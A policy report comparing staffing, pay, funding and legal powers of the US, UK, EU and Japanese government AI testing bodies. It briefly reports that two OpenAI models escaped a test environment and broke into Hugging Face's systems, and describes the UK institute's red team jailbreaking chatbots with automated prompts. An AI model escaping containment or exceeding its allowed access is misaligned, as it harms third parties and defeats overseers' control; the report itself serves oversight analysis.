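NIST has authority to hire directly for some technical posts because it faces a severe shortage of candidates. An undated advertisement on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site, sought a technical employee to evaluate models at CAISI under this authority. Managers didn't have to rank applicants or give preference to veterans. Candidates still had to take a drug test and disclose their finances, and they could not use a degree to meet the experience requirement. Someone with a new PhD in machine learning would have to present their research as work experience, which the rules allow.

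The appointment could last up to four years without a new competition, and might begin with the usual trial period, in this case one year. If every employee stayed exactly four years, a quarter of the staff would leave each year, about twice the rate at which people left the NRC in 2025. How much harm this turnover does depends on how long recruits need to become useful. If they took two years to qualify, only half of the staff would be qualified at any time, but if they took six months, almost 90% would be. Someone who has already evaluated models at a company may well need less than six months.

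The centre can also bring in people without making them federal employees. Guest researchers work there temporarily while employed by another institution, and non-profits can collaborate on particular projects. One team takes postdoctoral researchers through a fellowship programme at the National Academies. Universities can lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and other agencies can lend theirs at no charge. The Institute for Progress considers such loans useful stopgaps but too small to support even the minimal version of the centre.

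Security clearances are another obstacle. One NIST advertisement on USAJOBS for an expert in offensive hacking required a current top-level clearance because the work needed immediate access to classified intelligence. Few engineers at AI companies have such a clearance. Jobs that require one will probably become more common as more of the government's testing becomes classified.

The research post advertised in December 2025 paid between $120,579 and $195,200, the top of which is close to the ceiling for most federal staff. Kratsios told the House that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. Someone who turned down a company's offer of $600,000 a year, including shares, to take the top government rate would give up about $405,000 a year, or $1.6 million over a four-year appointment. NIST can use separate authorities to pay senior scientists somewhat more,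 though still far less than $600,000, and the Institute for Progress thinks team leaders will need those higher rates.

The centre therefore has to compete on other grounds. Its recruitment pages emphasise the national interest, the independence of a "startup within government" and an office in San Francisco. Kratsios wants people to join for "tours of duty", which would make short stays normal. Short stays would bring in people who know current models, and could work well if the centre overlapped appointments so that each tester trained a successor.

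In December 2025 the centre invited a wide range of AI experts to get in touch, but on 30 September 2026 none of the six teams listed on its careers page was hiring. NIST gives no reason. A shortage of money is a plausible explanation, because that was also the last day of the loan period and of the fiscal year. Uncertainty about who will run the centre is another. Earlier in 2026 NIST had asked its own advisory committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster.

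### Bills to put the centre into law

Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would make the centre a permanent unit of NIST and provide $20 million a year, twice the current appropriation but $7 million less than the president requested for 2027. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would also have supported the $100 million amendment.

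The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* dates from 26 February. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* describes a renewed bipartisan bill, evidently the same one, that would establish AI standards, a programme of testbeds and a prize competition. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

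A law would mainly protect the centre's existence. At present a commerce secretary can rename it, give it a new mission or close it without asking Congress. Once it was in statute, closing it would require another law, so companies and recruits could be more confident that it would still exist in five years. Its funding would be less certain, because a bill like this usually authorises spending that Congress must still appropriate each year.

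Legal status would do much less to protect the staff. The Pentagon's testing office had been required by law for more than 40 years when Hegseth removed most of its civilian posts, and the State Department kept one legally required office on its organisation chart after dismissing nearly all its working-level staff. To prevent similar cuts, Congress would have to set more specific requirements, such as a minimum number of technical posts, a fixed term for the director or the publication of unclassified results. Each would reduce the administration's flexibility, and a staffing minimum could quickly become outdated if AI takes over more of the testing.

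## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's counterpart to the US centre has far more money and probably several times as many staff, but it too has no statutory basis. It began as a taskforce that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched in June 2023 to build a team of AI researchers inside the government. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had told Sunak that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in May 2026. An early parliamentary answer, republished on the website Parallel Parliament, gave the taskforce's size as 14 researchers.

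That November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The institute's name and parent department have each changed once since then.

### What the 2025 change of name altered

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. According to the announcement, reproduced in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications and work more closely with the security agencies, but would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Thian reports in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* that it also gained a team to study criminal misuse of AI.

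The institute continued its research on AI systems that escape human control after the change. Ten days later, DSIT wrote to Parliament in its *Letter AI Security Institute* that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute's listed research areas still include alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended) and ways to control systems that are not fully aligned. It also kept some work on AI's effects on society, including a large study in *Science* of how chatbots change people's political opinions.

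Critics objected more to the institute's new partners. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) described the partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, as a turn towards military uses of AI, and warned that such uses carry serious security risks of their own. That is a reasonable concern about the institute's purpose, but the work of specialists in cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment was largely unchanged, so most of the technical staff had no obvious reason to leave.

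### Counting the staff

Published staff numbers are easy to misread because they count different groups.

| Date | Number | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14 | Researchers in the taskforce |
| February 2024 | Roughly 200 | All officials in the institute and DSIT's AI policy directorate together |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Technical staff only |
| May 2026 | Roughly 100 | All employees, according to the New York Times |
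| 2026 | Over 100 | Technical staff only |

The figure of 200 comes from a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It includes people who wrote AI policy, so comparing it with the latest figure would wrongly suggest that the institute had shrunk. The May 2024 figure comes from a progress report on the AI Security Institute's timeline, and the latest figure comes from the institute's home page, which adds that the team is growing quickly. The institute also employs policy, operations and strategy staff, so its total should be well above 100. The New York Times may have counted mainly technical staff.

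On these figures, the technical team more than tripled in about two years. It could have grown this much even if many people left. The parliamentary answers on the institute don't appear to give turnover or length of service, though an audit report or a freedom-of-information release might.

To see how many, suppose a team grows at a steady rate from 30 people to 100 in two years. Each year it loses some share of the people it started the year with, and hires enough to replace them and keep growing.

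| Annual attrition | Departures | Hires | People with two years' service at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 20% | 17 | 87 | 19 |
| 40% | 34 | 104 | 11 |

The bottom row ends with the same headcount as the top row, even though more people leave than the team had at the start. Fast growth lowers average experience even when nobody leaves, since 70 of the 100 people have less than two years' service. Publishing an annual count of leavers and the median length of service would show which row the institute most resembles, without revealing anything about its tests.

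### A civil-service salary with an allowance on top

The institute pays technical staff a base salary plus a technical allowance. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. Two undated advertisements from the institute list the full scale: *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, the older of the two, and *Expression of Interest*, which covers work on controlling AI agents and investigating their misbehaviour.

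| Level | Total pay | Base, older advert | Base, newer advert | Allowance, newer advert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

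The base salary is probably close to what an ordinary civil servant of the same grade earns. If so, the allowance roughly doubles a top specialist's pay. In the older advertisement, the allowance was £76,230 and the base was £68,770. These posts are also outside the government's pay framework for its other digital and data specialists.

Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the institute can give an expert a raise by increasing only the allowance. This avoids a problem in government, where a good engineer often has to become a manager to earn more.

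Between the two advertisements, base salaries rose by 8% to 12%, but total pay stayed the same because allowances fell by the same amounts. A civil-service pay rise is therefore worth little to these specialists unless the institute also raises total pay. It does slightly improve their pensions, because the employer contributes 28.97% of the base salary and nothing on the allowance. At the top level, the employer contributes about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the same rate applied to the whole £145,000.

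The top rate is worth about $195,000, almost exactly the ceiling on the main US civil-service scale, so pay cannot explain why the British team is so much bigger.

Both are far below what the companies offer. The New York Times reported that many of the institute's staff had turned down packages worth several million dollars, and that some called their work a "tour of duty". Someone who gave up $2 million a year for the top rate would take a pay cut of about 90%. In return, the institute offers early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and freedom from product deadlines. It also offers regular chances to publish, which the US centre has not done since June 2026. But even staff who feel strongly about public service may want higher pay after two or three years, for example to buy a house.

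### Clearance and residence

Security rules further limit who can be hired, though more for some posts than others. The strategic awareness job, which involves briefing senior decision makers on where AI is heading, required Security Clearance, for which applicants normally need to have lived in the UK for at least two years. Applicants also had to be willing to go through Developed Vetting, a more intrusive check.

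The newer advertisement is more flexible. It initially requires only the baseline check, with a strong preference for people who could pass a counter-terrorism check, and is open to applicants of any nationality. Foreigners can reach important technical posts, as Xander Davies, an American in his mid-twenties, leads the team that attacks models' safeguards. In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit there, although the newer advertisement mentions only British offices.

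Technical applicants submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and attend two to four interviews, according to the AI Security Institute's careers page. Some people join on secondment or as consultants. A job site listed the strategic awareness post as permanent, which is more secure than the US centre's appointments of up to four years.

### Budgets and new duties

Before the changes of summer 2026, the AI Security Institute described its funding as £66 million a year. Paying 100 technical staff the top rate of £145,000, with pensions but before payroll taxes, would cost about £16.7 million, or a quarter of that funding. Paying each of them another £50,000 would add £5 million. A shortage of money is therefore unlikely to explain why the top rate is no higher. The government's reluctance to pay public employees much more seems a more likely reason.

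Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that the government had allocated the institute £240 million, enough for about three and a half years at £66 million a year. The New York Times put the institute's total government backing at £360 million. These sums probably overlap, so adding them would overstate the budget.

In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported four days before the annual Budget. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* describes the money as support for the institute's testing and research. Neither report gives the period the money covers. Spread over three years, it would raise annual funding from £66 million to about £106 million.

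The same Budget may make the institute's recruitment harder. Professional Security (2026) lists several other bodies and programmes that will need similar people:

- a £165 million biosecurity initiative, which includes a new AI Biosecurity Lab
- a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go wrong
- a £70 million centre for finding weaknesses in the country's computer systems
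- an AI cyber security centre in Manchester.

If each of these hires five experienced people from the institute, the institute loses a fifth of its technical team, although those people all stay in government. The Biosecurity Lab and the agent unit seem likely to compete most directly for its staff, because the institute already works on both subjects.

Its own duties have grown too. In March 2025 it opened a £5 million fund for outside research, with grants of up to £200,000, according to DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. That July it launched the Alignment Project with over £15 million, according to DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026 the project had £27 million and was supporting 60 pieces of research. The institute has also taken on work against AI-generated child abuse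 material and on the security of AI voices. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* describes a partnership, including staff exchanges, with a new Australian institute.

Some of these duties add to the institute's expertise. Grants pay researchers who would not accept a civil-service salary or could not pass a residence test, and an exchange can teach both sides something. But specialists still have to choose the projects and judge the results, which leaves them less time to test models. The institute has had money to hire for its new work, unlike the US centre, whose appropriation stayed flat while its tasks multiplied. The institute is more likely to be short of experienced people to train new staff and check their work.

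### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted access because of the model's hacking ability. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and published its findings six days after the announcement. It found that Mythos was substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. The government wrote to business leaders the same month, urging company boards to take charge of their cyber defences.

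Six days is fast for this kind of work, although the institute may have had the model for some time before the announcement. Staff could say that Mythos was better than its predecessors only because they had run comparable tests on those models and kept the results. They also had ready-made tests, such as a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. An office that had to hire contractors and build such a test from scratch would have needed much longer.

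In-house testers also let the government check Anthropic's own account. A company may overstate a model's abilities to impress customers or understate them to avoid regulation, and ministers can't easily tell which. In this case the institute's results supported the company's warning. If they had shown that the warning was exaggerated, they would have been just as useful to a minister deciding whether to alert every business in the country.

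Attacking safeguards takes a different kind of skill. Davies's team sends a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it answers a request it should refuse, then tells the developer how it got the answer. The team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. Companies have a practical reason to keep cooperating with people who have this skill, because the companies learn about weaknesses before criminals find them.

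### Access depends on the companies

Companies can still choose whether to cooperate. In May 2024 a House of Commons committee praised the institute's recruitment but expressed "major concern" that it could not get access to developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. The early access to Mythos suggests that relations with at least one developer have improved greatly since then. But Anthropic could presumably refuse next time, and the institute would have no legal power to compel it.

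Accounts differ on how much the companies reveal about how they make their models. The institute describes "privileged access to their development approaches", while the New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Perhaps companies discuss their general methods but not the details. What testers know about training affects what they can conclude, because solving a puzzle is less impressive if the model practised on puzzles of that kind.

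A complete loss of early access would hinder the institute's work but not stop it. The institute can test open-weight models without permission, since anyone can download them. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyberattacks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A tester limited to open models would therefore see new cyber abilities perhaps half a year late. The institute could also test closed models after release, as any customer can, but it would lose the chance to get faults fixed before release.

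The institute and the companies also have financial and research ties. Anthropic and Amazon back the Alignment Project, and Google DeepMind has a research agreement with the institute. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits to use their models in the government's separate biosecurity work. These ties don't show that the testers have been lenient, and the testers have broken every model's safeguards, which suggests they haven't been. But the institute keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't check whether it has softened or withheld an awkward result.

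### People who move between the institute and the companies

Many of the institute's senior staff came from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer from 2024 to 2026, previously led OpenAI's governance team. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The White House removed a director of the US centre within days after noticing a similar background, but in Britain such a background seems to have been an advantage.

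The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. The company's value has since risen from about $4 billion to perhaps $900 billion. Hogarth called the decision expensive but right. An engineer who holds shares in a fast-growing company may face the same choice on a smaller scale, and for some, having to sell could be a bigger deterrent than the government salary.

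It is much harder to find out how many people have left the institute for industry. The pay gap and the talk of tours of duty suggest that some will return to industry. Testers who expect to do so have a reason to be lenient with a future employer. Former testers also know how the institute's evaluations work, so they could help a new employer build safer models or prepare for the tests. The institute could make such preparation harder by changing its tests often and sharing some of them with only a few people.

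### Leadership since 2025

The institute had an interim director for most of a year. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved up to run AI policy at DSIT in autumn 2025, and Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser around the same time and had to divide her attention between the two jobs.

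The interim period ended in August 2026, when Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser, became director and Beaumont returned to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The next month, the government announced that Leung would give up both full-time jobs for personal reasons. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the government promised a new AI adviser to the prime minister but did not name a new chief technology officer.

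Within about a year the institute had three directors and lost its full-time technology chief. It kept more knowledge than this turnover suggests, because most of these people stayed in or close to the institute. Leung is now vice-chair. De Zoete helped to set the institute up. The chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and later led the research and testing teams, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Ilott now runs the government's new AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026), and can explain decisions from the early years.

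### The move to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT on his first day as prime minister, in July 2026. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake" that would waste time. The Institute for Government, a think tank cited in the same article, estimates that each new department costs at least £15 million to set up and far more in lost productivity.

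These objections are strong for most of DSIT, because the government divided its work among several departments. They apply less to the institute, which moved in one piece. Its specialists did not have to compete for their own jobs, unlike staff in the State Department's 2005–2006 merger. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* also says the new arrangement gives the centre of government clearer control over AI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends cabinet, so the institute's findings have a shorter route to the people who can act on them. The move could still cause more mundane problems. For example, nearly half of a top specialist's pay is an allowance, which a new parent department might reconsider.

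The institute is still an ordinary part of a government department, so a future prime minister could probably merge or close it by the same kind of announcement, and Parliament would not necessarily have a say. It also has no regulatory power. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, and Feryal Clark, then the AI minister, replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, at the point where people use them. That October, when asked in the House of Lords about binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd stressed the institute's scientific research.

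A law could make the institute permanent, as the bills in Congress would do for the US centre. It could also, or instead, give the institute a right to test models before release. That right would make the institute less dependent on companies' goodwill, but a company that hands over a model because the law requires it may send fewer engineers to explain how it works. Most leading developers are American, and Britain could enforce the right only against companies that wanted to keep selling there.

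## The EU AI Office and Japan's AI Safety Institute

The European Union already has a legal right to examine AI models, which Britain's institute lacks. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), can demand documents and access to models, and can fine companies that refuse. Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) has no such powers and only about 30 staff. Both offices can expect many of their specialists to leave after a few years, because the AI Office is recruiting on time-limited contracts and J-AISI borrows people from companies and ministries.

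### The AI Office's enforcement powers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets rules for companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, as 高 explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus then changed some of the later dates, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

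| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties by the AI Office; labelling rules for chatbots and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for most high-risk AI systems (postponed) |
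| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products (postponed) |

Providers of the most advanced models must address large-scale risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. If the AI Office doubts that a company is doing so, it can request information, evaluate the model itself and order changes. It can also make the company restrict or withdraw the model, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report based on one by Politico. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

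These powers change what the specialists must be able to do. A British tester can report that a model's safeguards failed and let ministers decide how to respond, but a European tester may have to defend the same finding against a company facing a large fine. At 3% of sales, a firm with €40 billion in sales could owe €1.2 billion. The tester therefore has to document each step well enough to answer objections from the company's experts, and needs lawyers who understand the evidence.

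The EU AI Office first used its powers in August 2026, when it sent companies formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A paralegal could do much of the work of checking whether a summary exists, but judging whether a company tested its model properly takes the same rare skills that the British and American institutes are looking for.

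The office also handles public complaints and whistleblowers' reports, oversees AI built into the largest online platforms, and supports national authorities. Some of those authorities may need a lot of support, since only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points by March 2026. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the office's responsibilities at well over 100. Postponing the high-risk rules gives the office some relief, because people who join in early 2027 will have most of a year to learn the job before those rules apply.

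### A safety unit of about 37 people

| Date | Whole office | Unit for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 140 (planned for the opening in June) | – |
| May 2025 | 100, with 140 planned by the end of the year | – |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | More than 40 |
| July–August 2026 | About 145 | 36 or 37 |

The Commission announced that the EU AI Office would open with more than 140 staff, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported, but the office took about two years to reach that size. At one point in 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer. That would have made at least 160, so it either hired fewer people than planned or lost some of its existing staff.

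Only about a quarter of the staff work in the safety unit, which supervises the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in a parliamentary reply that the unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (quoted in Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Later reports put the number at 36 (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026) and 37 (tportal). A few people may have left, or the higher figure may include trainees or borrowed staff.

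There appears to be no public count of technical staff across the whole office, and no obvious public breakdown into permanent officials, temporary agents (who fill established posts for a limited time) and contract agents. The breakdown would be useful because permanent officials can stay until retirement, while many of the others eventually have to leave or find a different kind of post.

The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, who leads the AI Office, also ran the unit. In January 2026 the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. He had worked on telecoms policy, roaming charges and technology funding. Someone who knows how the Commission builds a case may be a good choice for a unit about to start enforcement, if he listens to his specialists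 on technical questions.

### Contracts of up to six years

In July 2026 the European Commission advertised about 40 posts for contract agents, who would join the AI Office during 2027 to strengthen enforcement. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes four kinds of job: technology specialist, legal officer, operations specialist and paralegal. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six years.

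Six years is long enough to learn the work and then do it well. But the 40 recruits will all arrive in 2027, so those who stay the maximum six years will all leave in 2033. If they arrived at an even rate instead and all stayed the full term, a sixth of them would leave each year. The office could avoid losing them together by spreading out its hiring or by helping some of them win permanent posts before 2033.

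A recruit's first renewal is less certain. Contracts that start in 2027 will come up for renewal in 2028, the first year of the EU's next long-term budget, which the member states and Parliament still have to agree on. The Commission also reserves the right to postpone or cancel the hiring. An engineer with a secure job in industry might reasonably wait to see what happens.

The AI Office's technology specialists are contract staff, a legal category that is an odd fit for their work. Contract staff across the EU institutions perform support tasks, according to a report published by the Council of the EU, and the AI Office advertised its posts as auxiliary. Yet the specialists may design tests for dangerous capabilities, run them on leading models and investigate companies.

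Candidates must be EU citizens, know one official EU language thoroughly, have a working knowledge of another and pass a standard computer-based test. The citizenship rule excludes most American and British engineers, although many of the leading AI companies and research groups are in those two countries. Britain's institute has opened some technical posts to applicants of any nationality.

EU institutions can employ foreigners under certain conditions, the Commission told Euronews (2025), but hiring one for a prominent post can be politically difficult. Fiona Scott Morton, an American economist, withdrew from a senior competition job at the Commission after critics including President Emmanuel Macron objected to her nationality. The AI Office's lead scientific adviser post was still vacant in May 2025. By August 2026 the Commission had named Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford,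 to the post, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

Pay is another obstacle. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report, attributes the slow recruitment largely to rigid EU pay levels. A contract agent's grade depends on the type of job and the person's qualifications and experience, so managers have little room to match a company's offer. The advertisement gives no salaries and mentions no equivalent of the British technical allowance, which can roughly double a specialist's pay.

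### Whether the office has enough people

Dagens PS cites an estimate by Théophile Touzet, an AI researcher, that about 35 people supervise the most powerful models, and adds that the work will probably require more than 150. If half of the 2027 recruits joined the safety unit and nobody left, the unit would have about 57 people. An early opinion article in European Business Review said that Britain had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight. On current figures, Britain's technical staff is a little under three times the size of the whole safety unit, and the British institute has no law to enforce.

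The number of people the unit needs depends mainly on how much testing it does itself. Thirty-seven people can probably read a dozen companies' safety reports and ask good questions about them, but they could not repeat all the companies' tests, especially if several new models came out in the same month. A workable compromise might be to check every company's methods and repeat a few tests chosen at random, so that companies can't predict which results the office will verify.

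Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules after Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, a member who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. His complaint is weak evidence of a staffing problem, because the AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers. Michael McNamara, an Irish member, worries that the US government will treat enforcement as an attack on American business.

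Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thinks the office might put all its enforcement effort into cyberattacks and loss of control because those risks get news coverage. The office has so few people that any priority takes specialists away from other work. None of these critics has done an audit like GAO's, with staffing records and interviews, so the size of any shortage is uncertain.

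The Commission has responded in part that it can call on other experts. Virkkunen told Müller that the EU's cybersecurity agency supports the AI Office's parent department, including that department's own cybersecurity unit. She added that from August, companies would have to provide information and, where necessary, access to their models. The office can also consult a new scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Outside experts can settle a difficult question about a particular risk, but the office's own staff still have to notice the problem and build the case.

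### Japan's institute inside another agency

Japan opened its institute on 14 February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), according to *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) from METI, the economy and industry ministry. IPA now also uses the name Innovation Platform Agency. Kenji Hiramoto, the institute's deputy director, told Mynavi News in *日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI* (2026) that it opened about a month and a half after the prime minister announced it. Placing it in an existing agency probably helped it open quickly, since IPA could employ its staff from the start.

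Twelve ministries and agencies and five public research and technology bodies take part in J-AISI. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy for the institute, and a steering committee chaired by the institute's director assesses its projects. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) calls the institute a "virtual organization" and acknowledges that its many layers make it hard to respond quickly. People from different organisations also work under different rules for handling information, which could make it very difficult to share confidential test results.

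Japan's AI Safety Institute had 35 staff in December 2025, 20 of them full-time, and about 30 in March 2026. Slides from J-AISI (2026) show that it had seven teams in December, six by March and three by July. The seven teams averaged five people each, including part-timers, so having fewer, larger teams should make it easier to cover for someone who leaves.

Its status report puts the staff of the EU AI Office at about 60, less than half the Commission's own figure. The report's estimate for the American centre, also about 60, should therefore be treated with caution, especially as it is nearly twice the number that the centre's $15 million budget seems able to support.

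### Specialists on loan from companies

Hiramoto said that at first, government officials handled policy while specialists from companies, public agencies and national laboratories handled the technology. More recently the institute has also recruited from ministries and companies that use AI.

AISI Japan's recruitment guide, *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025), describes how companies lend staff to the institute. The company signs a contract with IPA, and IPA pays the company a salary for the secondee, set on IPA's own scale. The secondee becomes an IPA employee but returns to the company one day a month to report back and find out what it needs. Highly specialised people can work for the institute two or three days a week instead. A company cannot bid for contracts its secondee works on, but it can bid for others.

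Secondment may be one of the few ways to get experienced people at government rates. The institute says in its status report that limits on civil servants' pay and conditions make recruitment harder. A company can top up a secondee's salary, and the secondee returns with international contacts and a good knowledge of safety testing. According to the guide, companies also get up-to-date information that confidentiality rules don't cover, and they can propose work for the institute to consider.

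The executive team works in a similar way. Akiko Murakami has led the institute since it opened while working as an executive at the insurer Sompo, and Hiramoto also runs an IPA centre. Both can give the institute only part of their time, but it has avoided the rapid leadership changes the American centre went through in 2026.

### What a loan of two or three years does to experience

The guide does not give the length of a secondment, and there appears to be no published average, but two or three years is a reasonable assumption. Suppose secondees fill all 20 full-time posts, arrive at an even rate, stay the whole term and are replaced as soon as they leave. The last row uses the EU's six-year limit for comparison.

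| Length of stay | Departures per year | Average time in post | Qualified, if learning takes six months | If it takes one year | If it takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 10 | 12 months | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Three years | 7 | 18 months | 17 | 13 | 7 |
| Six years | 3 | 36 months | 18 | 17 | 13 |

The length of the loan matters little if an engineer arrives already knowing most of the job, but a two-year secondee who needs two years to learn the work would leave just as they became qualified. The institute is in a better position than it appears from the table because some of its people have permanent jobs at IPA, but it has not published how many.

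A three-month overlap between each secondee and their successor would preserve a good deal of knowledge. For 20 posts, it would require the equivalent of two and a half extra posts if loans last two years, and fewer than two if they last three. Overlap would be most useful for work that depends on personal relationships. Members of the standards team, for example, have chaired committees that draft Japanese standards for AI, and a replacement needs time to earn the trust of the other committee members.

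Much of the institute's other work suffers less when someone leaves. The institute has mostly produced guides, training material and free software for testing AI systems, which a newcomer can read or run. Rotation also brings in people who have recently built or used AI in a business and know which advice companies will ignore as impractical. If 20 posts were filled by two-year loans, about 100 people would work at the institute over ten years. Unlike permanent staff, many of them would take what they learned back to their companies.

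### Doubling the staff and new duties

*Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (Asia News Network, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the government planned to double the institute's staff. The cabinet approved the plan that month and wanted the increase immediately, but the institute still had only about 30 people at the end of March. In a revised plan in July 2026, the government promised to strengthen the institute fundamentally, according to Jiji Press' *サイバー攻撃対策「不断に強化」*. No later headcount seems to be public, so it is unclear whether the staff has doubled. If it doubles quickly, there will be as many newcomers to train as existing employees.

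The institute's duties are also becoming more technical. Asia Today's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력* reports that a draft of the revised plan assigned the institute to evaluate AI models' cyber abilities, with access to the latest models through developers and foreign governments. The institute had already signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025.

Japan may soon regulate these models too. Its present AI law lets the government investigate, guide and advise companies, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). On 18 November 2026 a government working group proposed requiring domestic and foreign providers of powerful models to take safety measures and report to the state. Penalties would apply only to providers that failed to report or disobeyed an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The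 outline could still change before it becomes law.

If the institute examined those reports, using staff seconded from companies would become a bigger problem. Letting secondees spend a day each month back at their company does little harm when they are writing a public guide, but is much riskier when they have just seen a competitor's unreleased model or know which company the government may penalise. The institute could have permanent staff examine the reports and keep secondees for guides, standards and general research, but it would first need enough permanent staff who can test a model.

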